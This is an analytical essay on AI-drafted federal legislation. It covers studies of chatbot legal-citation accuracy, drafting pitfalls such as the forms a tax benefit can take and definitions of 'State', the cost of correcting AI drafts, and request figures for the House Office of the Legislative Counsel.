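The best models now almost never invent a section of law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 legal problems from Thai court decisions and checked the sections the models cited. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. Weaker models did far worse, with Nemotron 3 Nano Omni inventing 53 percent of its citations.

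Choosing the right section is much harder. The same study compared each model's citations with the court's using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses sections or adds others. Nearly all the proprietary models scored between 0.26 and 0.60 from memory, and between 0.46 and 0.66 with a tool that searched the law in force at the time of the decision. These scores probably overstate the error rate, since a model can cite a relevant section that the court did not mention. But the same models scored 0.86 to 0.92 when the researchers gave them the court's sections, so finding the right law was a large part of the difficulty.

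A correct section number doesn't show that the model has the current wording, either. In another experiment, Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models either the legal text in force at the time of the case or the current text. Where the rule had changed in between, using the wrong version lowered the answer quality score by 0.45 points out of 10 but barely changed the citation score. The wrong version would be a much bigger problem in an instruction to strike words, which needs the exact text.

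*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which covered 15 models and 5,140 citations, supports the same conclusion. Of those citations, 53.2 percent were correct, 45.2 percent pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6 percent pointed to a provision that did not exist. GPT-5.4 did best, with 90.3 percent correct. An AI judge graded the citations, but its verdicts matched those of a three-person legal team in 91 percent of a sample. GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's best model, so the top score today may well be higher.

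The closest test to American bills comes from Thomson Reuters, the legal publisher. *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (Bansal, Jindal and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude models on converting 153 state bills from Idaho and New Jersey into a structured format. One task was to match each citation to a standard identifier for the statute. Claude Opus scored 0.232 out of 1 without a lookup tool and 0.59 with one. The smaller Claude Sonnet scored 0.88 with the tool. Claude Haiku, smaller still, scored only 0.10 because it used the tool badly, but reached 0.80 when a separate agent handled only citations. The models could not have learned these identifiers in training, so Opus's score without lookup is weak evidence of how well Claude remembers the United States Code. The other scores are more informative because they show how much accuracy depends on whether a model uses a database properly.

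A well-known legal database doesn't guarantee a good answer either. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance laws. Westlaw's AI survey tool answered 58 percent correctly and the Lexis+ equivalent 64 percent. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50 percent. STARA, a Stanford research tool that keeps each provision together with its definitions and cross-references, scored 83 percent. Its score rose to 92 percent after the researchers found that government lawyers had left some laws out of the answer key. STARA can also search the United States Code, and *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani and Gailmard) reports that it makes leading models up to three times as accurate on complex statutory research as a general-purpose AI system.

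Newer chatbots have not always been better at citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents. A GPT-4o model from mid-2024 invented or mismatched 1.23 percent of its case citations, compared with 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These figures don't cover statutes, and GPT-5.1 is now an old model too. The Thai results suggest that outright invention has since become rare among the best models.

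None of these studies tested amendatory instructions in federal bills, but they suggest fairly clearly that a draft from a leading chatbot will rarely cite a section that doesn't exist and will more often cite a real one that is wrong for the purpose. A small or free model without search may make both errors.

### How errors add up

Even a low error rate matters in a long bill. As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot gets each citation right 98 percent of the time and the bill has 40 citations. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.98 to the 40th power, or about 45 percent. With 99.9 percent accuracy the chance would be about 96 percent, and with the 90.3 percent that GPT-5.4 reached on Colombian law it would be less than 2 percent.

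Real errors probably cluster within bills, because a model that puts a Code number where an Act number belongs is likely to do so throughout a bill. At the same average error rate, clustering means that more bills have no errors and the rest have more errors each than if errors were independent.

### Hershowitz's "thousands of bugs"

Hershowitz told Politico, as The Next Web reports, that incorrect statutory references are "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system". The comparison with software is good because laws can depend on one another as programs do, and a wrong reference may do no visible harm until someone relies on it. A single defence bill can amend hundreds of existing provisions, so a Congress that enacted AI-drafted text without checking it could introduce thousands of faulty citations quite quickly.

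But "guaranteed" is too strong. A wrong citation gets into the law only if Congress enacts it, and the Office's lawyers and committee staff usually handle a bill that advances. House software can also flag some changes that don't fit the existing text, and the Senate has its own drafting lawyers. None of the coverage of Politico's article names an enacted law with a citation error from a chatbot.

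These checks miss some errors. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel lists misspellings and defective cross-references among the errors that legislation sometimes contains, and people made such errors long before chatbots existed. The Code's editors can't silently correct them, so they print a misspelling as Congress enacted it and add a footnote where necessary. If an amendment doesn't fit the text, they sometimes carry it out as Congress probably intended and explain this in a note, and sometimes record that they could not carry it out. Courts can also decide that a provision remains law despite a drafting error. In 1993 the Supreme Court had to decide whether Congress had accidentally repealed a banking provision 75 years earlier. The question arose from misplaced quotation marks in a 1916 Act, and the Court held that the provision had survived.

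Congress can also pass technical corrections, but they may take years. The drafters of the 2017 tax law meant to let shops and restaurants deduct the cost of interior improvements immediately, but they left out a necessary provision. Businesses had to spread the deduction over 39 years until Congress fixed the mistake in March 2020. Well-funded businesses lobbied for that correction, whereas a wrong cross-reference in a small grant programme may have nobody to press for a fix. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel (2026) prepares follow-up bills that correct errors in positive-law titles, among other technical changes, but it also notes in its slides that policy bills take priority and that such work has few advocates.

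Hershowitz's warning is therefore most persuasive for errors that are easy to overlook. If a bill tries to strike words that aren't in the law, a lawyer or the House's software has a good chance of catching the error. But a reference to a real but wrong subsection reads normally, and a reviewer will find the mistake only by looking up the provision and checking whether it is the one the sponsor meant.

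## Wrong legal terms and definitions

A bill that uses the wrong legal term can cite every law correctly and read as smoothly as one with the right term, yet do something its sponsor never intended. Wade Ballou, who led the Office until 2024, told Politico that AI has trouble choosing the right form for federal money, which might be a "tax credit, tax deduction, tax exclusion or a grant", according to The Next Web.

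### What $1,000 is worth in each form

Suppose a member wants to help families with large ambulance bills and tells a staffer to "get them $1,000". Congress could use any of the four:

- An exclusion leaves some income out of the total on which a household pays tax. The Tax Policy Center's *Tax Expenditures* gives the example of employer-provided health insurance.
- A deduction also lowers taxable income, but the household counts the income first and then subtracts the deduction.
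- A credit lowers the tax itself. A nonrefundable credit can bring the tax down to zero but no further, and the household loses the rest. With a refundable credit, the government pays out the difference.
- A grant is a payment from a government agency, outside the tax system.

Suppose one household is in the 22 percent tax bracket and owes more than $1,000 in income tax, and another is in the 10 percent bracket and owes $300.

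| Form of the $1,000 | Gain to the household in the 22 percent bracket | Gain to the household in the 10 percent bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Nonrefundable credit | $1,000 | $300 |
| Refundable credit | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Deduction | $220 | $100 |
| Exclusion (income tax only) | $220 | $100 |
| Grant | $1,000 | $1,000 |

These figures hold if the $1,000 doesn't move the richer household into a lower bracket, neither household has other credits, both can claim the deduction, and the grant is tax-free. If the grant were taxable, the households would keep $780 and $900.

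The assumption about the deduction matters most. Many deductions are open only to people who itemise, which means listing deductions one by one instead of taking the standard amount. The Tax Policy Center expected only about 10 percent of taxpayers to itemise in 2025, most of them relatively well off. If the bill created an itemised deduction, the poorer household would probably get nothing.

An exclusion can also reduce payroll tax, which funds Social Security and part of Medicare. Employees pay 7.65 percent on most wages, so excluding $1,000 of wages from payroll tax would save each household another $76.50. But the Joint Committee on Taxation, which advises Congress on tax bills, notes that employment taxes can have exclusions separate from those in the income tax. A bill that changes only the income tax rules will generally leave payroll tax unchanged.

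A refundable credit and a grant are worth the same to these households, but a family gets the credit by filing a tax return, while a grant requires an agency to take applications and decide who qualifies. Existing law provides money for tax refunds, and bills that create refundable credits normally add them to a list in section 1324 of title 31. The agency can't pay grants until Congress appropriates money, which means giving the agency legal authority to spend it.

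The wrong choice can also defeat a bill's purpose completely. The counties in the rural ambulance bill owe no federal income tax, so a nonrefundable credit for buying a new ambulance would be worth nothing to them.

A draft can take the wrong form when the request behind it is vague. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027* describes special exclusions, deductions and credits as possible alternatives to spending programmes, and a member who wants the government to "help with ambulance costs" could mean any of them. A leading chatbot can explain the differences to a staffer who asks, so Ballou's warning is more convincing when the staffer doesn't know to ask. TaxProf Blog notes that the same distinctions confused congressional staff long before generative AI.

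### Who counts as a State

One unnamed person who works with the Office gave the other reported example. A bill that defines "state" as only the 50 states can shut Washington DC and tribal nations out of a federal programme.

Federal law has no single definition of "State" to copy. Three of the several pandemic relief funds in neighbouring sections of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* define the term differently.

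| Provision | Who counts as a "State" |
|---|---|
| Section 801, the 2020 relief fund | The 50 states, DC, Puerto Rico and four other territories |
| Section 802, the 2021 fiscal recovery fund | The 50 states and DC |
| Section 804, the 2021 capital projects fund | The 50 states, DC and Puerto Rico |

None of the three definitions covers tribal nations. Each section defines "Tribal government" separately and sets money aside for tribes, so a drafter who wants to include them has to do more than add DC and every territory to the list of states.

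A term that a bill leaves undefined may be defined elsewhere in law. According to *Understanding Federal Legislation* (Killion, 2022), a Congressional Research Service legal guide, courts look first for a definition in the bill itself and in the statute it amends. The opening sections of the U.S. Code, often called the Dictionary Act, give default meanings for a few common words, such as "person" and "vessel". If no definition applies, courts generally use the word's ordinary meaning at the time of enactment.

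The Dictionary Act doesn't define "State." Delegate Stacey Plaskett of the US Virgin Islands tried to add a definition with *H.R. 1032* (2023), which would have included every territory in the term unless a law excluded that territory, explicitly or otherwise. The bill did not become law and did not mention tribes.

A bill's effect can depend on which statute it amends. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel reminds clients in its drafting guide that the definitions already in force where new text is inserted also apply to that text. For example, a bill creating ambulance grants might amend the Public Health Service Act, which already defines "State" to include DC and the territories. Unless the new section defines "State" differently, those places are eligible, even if the sponsor didn't consider them.

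A new definition can also clash with the old one. Suppose the ambulance section defines "State" as the 50 states but divides the money by a formula from elsewhere in the same Act. The formula would assign shares to DC and Puerto Rico, but the new section would give the agency no authority to pay them. The agency would have to decide whether to withhold that money or divide it among the states, and someone might sue over the decision.

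Copying from a neighbouring section doesn't always help, because many definitions apply only within their own section. The three definitions in the pandemic fund sections all begin "In this section". If Congress added a section for another fund beside them, none of those definitions would apply to it unless Congress expressly adopted them.

### Other hazards in official drafting guidance

Official guidance warns about other wording that looks harmless. The following hazards apply to drafting in general, and Politico does not report that its sources named them as AI errors.

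**"Shall" and "may".** If a bill says that the Secretary "shall" make grants to rural counties, the Secretary has to make them, but if it says "may", the Secretary can lawfully make none. The Office's guide describes "may not" as a firm prohibition and recommends it over "shall not", which is open to some arcane readings. In a less obvious case from Killion, an official who "shall have the authority to" adopt rules doesn't have to adopt any.

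A definition with "means" is a complete list, while one with "includes" leaves room for more. A rescue boat could qualify as an "emergency vehicle" if the term "includes" an ambulance or a fire engine, but not if it "means" an ambulance or a fire engine. The Office advises against "includes, but is not limited to", because a court that finds the longer phrase in one place may treat a plain "includes" elsewhere as a complete list. Lawyers often use the longer phrase in contracts, so a chatbot may well reproduce it in a bill.

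**Authorising and appropriating.** "There are authorized to be appropriated $50,000,000" provides no money, though it sounds like a promise of $50 million. Congress still has to appropriate the funds, usually in a separate spending bill, and it may provide less or nothing. The provision for the 2020 relief fund does provide money, because it uses the words "there are appropriated". According to the Office's guide, a law requiring an agency to act already carries an implied authorisation of unlimited size. An explicit authorisation is meant to limit the amount or the years. A member who adds one to guarantee funding therefore caps the programme's funding without guaranteeing any.

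A chatbot will probably include a sentence authorising appropriations in most grant bills, since so many existing bills contain one. This is usually correct, because the House leaves appropriations to a different committee. But a member may announce $50 million for rural ambulances in the mistaken belief that the bill provides the money, when it only authorises a later appropriation.

### Choices that nobody made

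If the staffer asks a chatbot for a refundable credit, the draft will very likely include the word "refundable", but if she asks only for a tax credit, the model tends to use wording common in similar passages of its training text. Most federal tax credits are nonrefundable, according to the Tax Policy Center, so the poorer household could easily end up with $300 because she left "refundable" out of the prompt.

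Common wording is often a good default because it reflects the habits of many experienced drafters. A model that closely imitated federal grant programmes would usually include DC in its definition of "State". The narrow definition in Politico's example may have come from everyday English, where "all 50 states" is a common phrase, or from the staffer's prompt. Neither the draft nor the prompt is public, so these explanations are guesses.

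A chatbot can also ask what the user wants or list its assumptions after the bill. But if the staffer emails only the statutory text, the Office's lawyer never sees those questions or assumptions.

The lawyer may then receive a draft containing the sentence "The term 'State' means each of the 50 States." The member may want to limit the cost, or may object on principle to funding the territories this way. It is also possible that the staffer forgot about DC, or that the model supplied the sentence and nobody noticed it. The lawyer cannot tell which from the text. An unusual definition in an experienced lawyer's draft suggests that somebody had a reason for it, because writing it took deliberate effort. That inference is much weaker for AI-drafted text, so the lawyer has to ask the client.

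People can disagree about whether wording was deliberate even when humans wrote it. The law creating the 2020 relief fund defines "State" to include DC, but it guarantees at least $1.25 billion only to a state "that is 1 of the 50 States". DC had to share $3 billion with the territories by population, and the D.C. Auditor (2023) put the city's expected share at $495 million. Anyone who checked only the definition would have thought DC was treated like a state.

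Eleanor Holmes Norton, the District's delegate in the House, first treated the wording as a mistake. In her office's *Norton Calls for Critical Fix to Senate Coronavirus Bill* (2020), she said she had asked the Senate to fix "what I believe was an oversight". Senate Republicans refused, according to her office's *Norton to Fight to Retroactively Fix D.C. Treatment*. After the bill became law, she said they had done it intentionally, in a statement reproduced in the Bahamas Chronicle's *Norton Decries Unprecedented Unfairness to D.C. in Third Coronavirus Bill*. Their refusal shows that they were content with the result, but not whether the person who first wrote the words meant to exclude DC from the guarantee.

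Congress made up the difference a year later. U.S. Code section 802 gives DC an extra payment equal to $1.25 billion minus what it had received from the first fund. The extra payment came to about $755 million. DC had a delegate who read the draft within a day and a sympathetic majority in the next Congress, but a small tribe accidentally left out of a grant programme may have neither.

### How courts treat these mistakes

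Killion explains that courts may read a statute as if it were correct when a drafting error is obvious or technical, such as a cross-reference to a subsection that doesn't exist. Otherwise they presume that Congress meant what it wrote, and will not rewrite a law just because it is imprecise or has a loophole. Congress sometimes leaves DC out of a definition on purpose, so the omission is not an obvious error. A court would very probably enforce such a definition, even if a chatbot had written it and no member had noticed the omission.

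The U.S. Supreme Court's *Puerto Rico v. Franklin Cal. Tax-Free Trust* (2016) depended on the definition of "State" in the Bankruptcy Code. Chapter 9 lets a city or public utility restructure its debts with its state's authorisation, and another provision bars states from setting up their own bankruptcy schemes for such bodies. The definition had long included Puerto Rico, but in 1984 Congress added an exception "for the purpose of defining who may be a debtor under chapter 9".

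Puerto Rico's public utilities were deep in debt, and the exception kept them out of Chapter 9. The island therefore passed its own restructuring law, and argued that if it wasn't a state for Chapter 9, the bar on state schemes couldn't apply to it either. The Court held, by five votes to two, that the exception covered only who may be a debtor, so Puerto Rico was still a "State" under the bar. The utilities could use neither federal bankruptcy nor the island's substitute. Congress passed a separate law for Puerto Rico's debts later that month. The record of the 1984 change does not explain why Congress made it, so the Court could not say what the exception was for.

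The outcome of *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), which Killion describes, also depended on a definition. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, protects a "whistleblower" from retaliation and defines the word as someone who gives information to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Somers had reported suspected violations to his company's senior management but not to the Commission. Most people would call him a whistleblower, and an appeals court let him sue. The Supreme Court reversed because a court must follow an explicit definition even when it departs from ordinary usage.

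The Court is sometimes more forgiving. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, offered tax credits to people who bought insurance through an exchange "established by the State". Many states had let the federal government set up their exchanges, and on a literal reading several million of their residents would have lost the credits. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the majority decided that the phrase was ambiguous in context and that the credits were available in every state. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, writing that the Court had no authority to dismiss the law's terms as a "drafting fumble".

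People wrote all three statutes years before ChatGPT existed. The health law went through months of debate and still contained three sections numbered 1563.

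## Why correcting a draft can take longer than writing one

A lawyer can change "the 50 States" to "the 50 States and the District of Columbia" in a few seconds, but finding the phrase in a long draft and learning whether the member wanted DC in the programme take much longer. According to one unnamed adviser cited by The Next Web, the Office spends "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than it would need to write a new draft. If that is right, most of the time probably goes to finding such problems and asking members what they intended.

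### What a lawyer does with supplied text

Suppose the rural ambulance bill reaches the Office as twelve pages from a chatbot. The lawyer has to work out what policy the draft contains. It will include answers to most of the questions the Office usually asks, but it will rarely say what problem the bill should solve, which is the first question in the Office's *Quick Guide to Legislative Drafting* (2012). If the draft pays only counties that own their ambulances, it leaves out counties that hire a private company. The member may have wanted that, or the chatbot may have filled a gap in the prompt.

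The lawyer also checks the draft's citations and definitions against current law. A correct citation takes about as long to check as a wrong one, so a more accurate chatbot saves no checking time unless the lawyer feels able to skip some checks. If she wrote the draft herself, she would look up only the provisions she had decided to use, but with a supplied draft she has to look up everything it cites, including provisions the bill never needed.

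Only the client can answer some of the lawyer's questions. A staffer who made the choices in the draft herself may answer in five minutes. If the text came from an association, the staffer has to ask its lobbyist, who may have to ask someone else. These exchanges might take an hour or two of the lawyer's time but delay the bill by a week, so the adviser's "more time" could mean either hours of work or days of waiting.

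Suppose a draft bill gives grants to counties, and the lawyer learns that private ambulance companies should qualify too. Changing the definition of "eligible county" is easy, but the draft also allocates the money by county population, which a company doesn't have. It may also require the county's governing board to approve each application, and punish misuse by withholding road grants that a company never receives. The lawyer has to find every provision that depends on the old definition, and any she misses will contradict the rest of the bill. Sometimes she has to change so much that she might as well write new text.

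The lawyer then has to explain her changes to the member's office, which may be attached to its draft. For *Constituencies and Control in Statutory Drafting* (2019), Oei and Osofsky interviewed 26 government lawyers who had worked on tax legislation. One told them that members' offices sometimes add a heading, or repeat a point that a cross-reference already covers, purely for messaging. Another said that members pay little attention to statutory wording but hear about it from the people pressing for the bill. So a lawyer who deletes a redundant sentence may have to convince a staffer that the substance hasn't changed, and the staffer may then have to convince a lobbyist.

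### When supplied text saves time

Supplied text saves the Office time only if

> R + Q + F < D

where R is the time the lawyer spends reading and checking the draft, Q is the time she spends on questions to the client, and F is the time she spends fixing the text and explaining the changes. D is the time she would need to draft the bill from scratch, including the questions she would ask before starting.

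Several of the lawyers who spoke to Oei and Osofsky said that drafters may reuse the text of earlier proposals when an idea comes back. A chatbot's draft may therefore save less time than it seems to, because the Office might otherwise start from an old bill it has already checked.

The table shows two cases with invented numbers. In the first, an experienced aide decides on the policy, uses Claude to put it into words, and compares the result with the current statute. In the second, a staffer types one line into a chatbot and forwards the answer without reading it.

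| Hours of the lawyer's time (invented numbers) | Two-page amendment from the aide | Twelve-page bill from the one-line prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and checking (R) | 1 | 5 |
| Questions (Q) | 0.5 | 4 |
| Fixing and explaining (F) | 1.5 | 7 |
| Total with supplied text | 3 | 16 |
| Drafting from scratch (D) | 5 | 12 |
| Result | Saves 2 hours | Loses 4 hours |

A lawyer can spend 16 hours correcting a draft when writing a new one would have taken 12, because she learns how bad the draft is only by reading it. After 5 hours of reading, the repair will take another 11 hours and a new draft would take 12, so repair is quicker unless the reading has taught her enough about the policy to speed up a new draft. If she had recognised after half an hour that the draft was hopeless and started again, she would have finished in 12.5 hours. The time lost to a bad draft therefore depends heavily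 on how soon she can tell that it is bad.

The lawyer may also not be free to discard the draft. Oei and Osofsky cite research by Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman, who found that legislative counsel may have limited leeway to change text that lobbyists supply. If the client insists on keeping the draft, the lawyer has to repair it, even when she can see that writing a new one would be quicker.

The formula leaves out the staffer's time. Few staffers would otherwise have written twelve pages of statute by hand, which takes days. Most could have sent the Office a paragraph of plain English, which takes about as long to write as a prompt. An unread AI draft therefore saves the staffer very little work, though it gives her something to show the member and possible co-sponsors before the Office has started.

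### Starting from policy, as Ward Hussey did

Hussey, who worked in the Office from 1946 to 1989 and rose to lead it, questioned tax staff closely before he wrote any statutory text. People who had worked on tax bills with him described these sessions to Oei and Osofsky. He relied mainly on the nonpartisan staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation for answers. He and his deputy, John Buckley, then took charge of the wording.

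Staff could point out problems with that wording, but nobody brought alternative text. One interviewee said that Hussey would literally throw people out of the room. Several could not imagine him accepting a first draft from a lobbyist, or even from a member's office, and guessed that he would have ripped it up. He kept R in the formula at zero by refusing to read other people's bills.

For the tax credit for rehabilitating buildings, for example, the drafters had to turn "rehabilitation", a murky concept, into a rule that people could apply. One interviewee recalled that Hussey and Buckley settled on a requirement to keep three of the building's walls. The number is somewhat arbitrary, but a tax inspector can check the requirement by counting walls. The people who had agreed on the policy could also see that the drafters had made a choice, and could object to it.

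Suppose a staffer asks a chatbot for the same credit, and the draft requires the owner to keep half the original floor area. That rule may be workable, but the lawyer who receives it doesn't know whether anyone considered measuring walls instead, so she has to reopen a question that the client may think is closed. If she just asks whether the client meant floor area, the client can easily say yes without thinking about what should count as rehabilitation, which is the question she would have asked if she had started from the policy.

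The interviews are limited evidence. Some interviewees were recalling the 1980s or earlier, Oei and Osofsky found interviewees partly through referrals, and the House Office of the Legislative Counsel declined to take part, citing confidentiality. The accounts also don't all agree. One interviewee said the usual process "basically fell apart" with gigantic bills at the end of a session, when members' aides wrote text themselves and legislative counsel gave it only "a cursory look".

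Hussey's method would be hard to copy across the whole House. It depended on members agreeing on policy first, and on a small group of specialists in a single subject. Since 1970, the Office has also had a duty to advise members on other people's drafts, which fits poorly with discarding them. Interviewees said that once the Ways and Means Committee wanted statutory text before its meetings, staff had to settle more of the language before members had given guidance, and sought more drafting help from lobbyists.

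TaxProf Blog describes AI drafting as a further step in the same direction, because a chatbot can turn an idea into statutory text without any of the discussion that Hussey insisted on. But the blog also suggests that people who use chatbots iteratively could recover some of what happened in his drafting room. For instance, a staffer could have a chatbot question her about ambulance policy, then send the Office her answers instead of a bill. The lawyer would then have fewer questions to ask and no draft bill to check.

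### What AI adds to an old problem

In March 2026, Burke said that outside text, whether written by a human or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review. The Next Web, which reported the remark, does not specify what he was comparing it with. If he meant longer than text by the Office's own lawyers, few people would be surprised, and outside text could still save time overall. If he meant longer than drafting the bill afresh, he was agreeing with the unnamed adviser, at least about many drafts. Because the remark covers all outside text, it is not evidence that AI drafts are worse than outside drafts written by people.

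One reason to still expect AI drafts to be more trouble is that AI lets people produce text they could not have produced before. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) describes a similar development in the courts, where AI can make it easier for individuals to draft and file a complaint without necessarily making the complaint any good. More people now represent themselves, and there is some evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints at higher rates. The Office cannot dismiss a member's bad draft the way a judge can dismiss a bad complaint. Extra drafts add to the total work, though volume alone doesn't make any one draft slower to correct than to write.

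Each draft takes longer to correct when the sender doesn't understand it. A trade association's lawyer who wrote a strange exception into the ambulance bill can probably explain why, but a staffer who forwarded a chatbot's answer can't. If the staffer asks the chatbot, it will produce a plausible reason whether or not there ever was one. Q can therefore differ greatly between two drafts with the same errors.

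Chatbots also make it harder to spot a bad draft early. Before chatbots, an amateur's bill usually looked amateurish. A lawyer who read that "the government must fix this ambulance crisis immediately" knew at once to keep the idea and write a new draft. A chatbot's draft looks like a real bill, so the lawyer may spend hours on it before she discovers that the grant formula and the definition of a county don't fit together. By then, it may be quicker to keep repairing the draft than to start over.

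*From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a related difficulty for lawyers who use AI to write court filings. Without evidence of where a tool tends to fail on a particular task, a lawyer must either verify everything or accept significant risk. The paper calls this the "verification-value paradox". Experience is an unreliable guide, because models change continuously and often perform inconsistently even under the same version name. A lawyer at the Office may learn over the years that one lobbyist always gets the effective date wrong, but she can't learn a chatbot's usual errors in the same way, especially when nobody has told her which chatbot produced the text, or whether one did.

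### What studies have measured

There appear to be no published figures on how long the Office takes to review any kind of draft. In his April 2025 testimony to appropriators, Burke said he wanted to reduce turnaround times but didn't say what they were. Measurements of whether AI saves time come from other kinds of work, and most show that it does.

*Editing with AI* (2025) compared three ways for doctors to answer patients' questions, such as whether cataract surgery involves a needle in the eye. Doctors took an average of 52.0 seconds to write an answer from scratch, 27.9 seconds to edit an AI draft by hand, and 46.4 seconds when they told the AI what to change. Editing by hand cut the time by 46 percent, even though one doctor complained of "a maze of information in the AI answers". But a doctor already knows whether the operation involves a needle, can read the draft in seconds, and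 needs nobody's permission to change it. So R was small and Q was close to zero for these answers, but both would be substantial for the ambulance bill.

*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied beginners writing audio descriptions, which help blind viewers follow the action in videos. Compared with writing from scratch, drafts from a purpose-built system cut their time by more than half, while drafts from an AI without the same guidance saved only a little. The weaker drafts needed much more deletion and more major rewriting. Even with the better drafts, people could miss subtle mistakes or stick too closely to the AI's wording. These were novices with no statutes to check, but the pattern is the one the formula predicts, since F grows as draft quality falls.

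Some of the most impressive reported time savings exclude the time spent correcting the draft. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) tested AutoIND, a commercial tool that drafts summaries for applications to begin human trials of a new drug. For one application, the tool produced a complete first draft from 18,870 pages of source documents in 3.7 hours. Drafting by hand would have taken an estimated 100 hours, based on past projects. If both figures are right, experts could spend up to 96 hours correcting the draft before the saving disappeared. A drug company that saves time on drafting also does the correcting. But when a staffer sends the Office a chatbot's bill, the Office has to correct it, however little effort the draft took to produce.

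In legal work, the most relevant trial gave AI to the reviewer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a tool for checking debt cases in which the creditor asks to win because the debtor never responded. People with the tool were both faster and more accurate. The paper also summarises two experiments from 2024. In one, 59 law students completed drafting assignments much faster with GPT-4, with little or no change in quality. In the other, 206 law students reviewed legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting reduces R because it directs the reader to the words that matter. A summary adds text to read, and a careful reader still has to compare it with the original.

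The Congressional Research Service tried using AI to reduce a backlog of bill summaries. Its director, Karen Donfried, told the House Administration Committee in June 2026 that less than 3 percent of the results met its standards (FedScoop, 2026). She asked for a recurring $1.6 million for more specialised models and five specialist staff to improve on this. The 3 percent figure doesn't directly measure how long corrections take, because a summary can fail over one misleading word or because it needs a complete rewrite. But it suggests that text about legislation can need expert attention nearly every time.

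None of these studies found that correcting AI text took longer than writing without AI, so the adviser's claim is doubtful as an average across all AI-assisted drafting. It is more believable for long bills that nobody read before sending, which none of the studies tested. The Office's lawyers may also be thinking of those bills when they talk about AI. If an aide checks a two-page amendment that Claude drafted and it arrives in good order, the lawyer has no reason to suspect that a chatbot wrote it and will probably credit the aide.

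## How much of the Office's workload comes from AI

Politico cited a 72 percent rise in requests to the Office, but that figure covers only the first 60 days of the 119th Congress, in early 2025. The Next Web compared it with a newer figure from Burke's March 2026 testimony, a 5.7 percent rise over the first 13 months. Both figures count all requests, whether or not they included text from a chatbot.

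### A surge that faded

| Requests to the Office | 118th Congress | 119th Congress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Rest of the first 13 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |
| First 13 months in total | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |

The middle row is calculated by subtraction. By early March 2025, the Office had received 2,352 more requests than at the same point two years before. Eleven months later the difference had shrunk to 1,260, because requests after the first 60 days ran about 6 percent below the previous Congress. If requests had stayed 72 percent higher, as they were in the first 60 days, the 13-month total would have been about 37,800.

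The start of the 119th Congress was unusually busy. The Office received about 94 requests a day at first and about 53 a day afterwards, compared with about 55 and then 56 a day in the 118th.

The subtraction is valid only if both sets of figures count the same thing. Burke described the 60-day figures as "requests for legislation", which might exclude amendments, while the 13-month figures might include them. The 6 percent fall would then be unreliable, though each published comparison could still be correct.

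The 2025 government shutdown may explain some or all of the fall in requests. Congress failed to pass its spending bills on time, and many legislative branch activities had to shut down from 1 October until funding arrived on 12 November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). At the previous Congress's pace, the Office would have received about 2,400 requests in those 43 days. If it received a little over half that, the shutdown alone would account for the whole shortfall. The 118th Congress was also disrupted when the House went three weeks without a Speaker in October 2023, so the two disruptions may partly cancel out. Still, AI could have added some requests in late 2025 while the shutdown prevented others.

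### Why early 2025 was busy

A bill that has not become law expires when a Congress ends, so members who still want it have to introduce it again. Many ask the Office to update the old text in January and February. Members introduced 9 percent more bills in the 118th Congress than in the 117th, so there were more left to reintroduce.

The comparison period was also slow because the House took until January 7, 2023 to elect a Speaker, and members could not introduce bills before then. Two years later, the House elected a Speaker on the first day. Republicans had also just gained control of the Senate and the White House while keeping the House, so their members had a better chance of turning a bill into law and more reason to ask for one early.

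The Office had recently opened its "formatting only" track, which may have added to the count because some people who used it might previously have sent their text straight to the House clerk. The testimony doesn't include the number of such requests.

Apart from the 9 percent, none of these explanations is quantified, and together they may not account for the full 72 percent increase in requests. In Burke's figures, requests grew much faster than introduced bills, which rose 39 percent over the same 60 days, from 1,259 to 1,744. The Office therefore received 3.2 requests for every bill introduced, up from 2.6. AI could have contributed to that rise, because a chatbot makes it easy to send in speculative drafts that are never introduced. But a backlog would also raise the ratio, because a bill that the Office hasn't finished can't be introduced, and Burke was describing backlogs at the time.

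The timing of the surge in requests is evidence against AI as the main cause. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported that the House did not announce it would adopt Microsoft's Copilot until September 2025, after technical staff had begun testing it in June. Staffers and lobbyists could already use ChatGPT and Claude, so some of the early requests very probably contained AI-drafted text. But AI use in the House spread over the following year and the models improved, so if AI had caused the surge, requests should have kept rising, but they fell back.

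Burke did not attribute the surge to AI either. In his April 2025 statement, he presented it as the continuation of a trend over several Congresses. He mentioned AI once, to say that the Office was working with others to understand its uses, benefits and risks. He was asking for a larger budget, so he had good reason to mention any new source of work he had seen.

### Growth before ChatGPT

The longer trend began well before chatbots could draft bills. The figures below leave out resolutions. The staffing figures are for the second session of each Congress, and Burke's table does not go back to the 114th.

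| Congress | House bills introduced | Attorneys at the Office | Average experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114th (2015–2016) | 6,536 | – | – |
| 115th (2017–2018) | 7,401 | 47 | 15.5 years |
| 116th (2019–2020) | 9,067 | 53 | 12.8 years |
| 117th (2021–2022) | 9,709 | 59 | 12.3 years |
| 118th (2023–2024) | 10,564 | 68 | 11.4 years |

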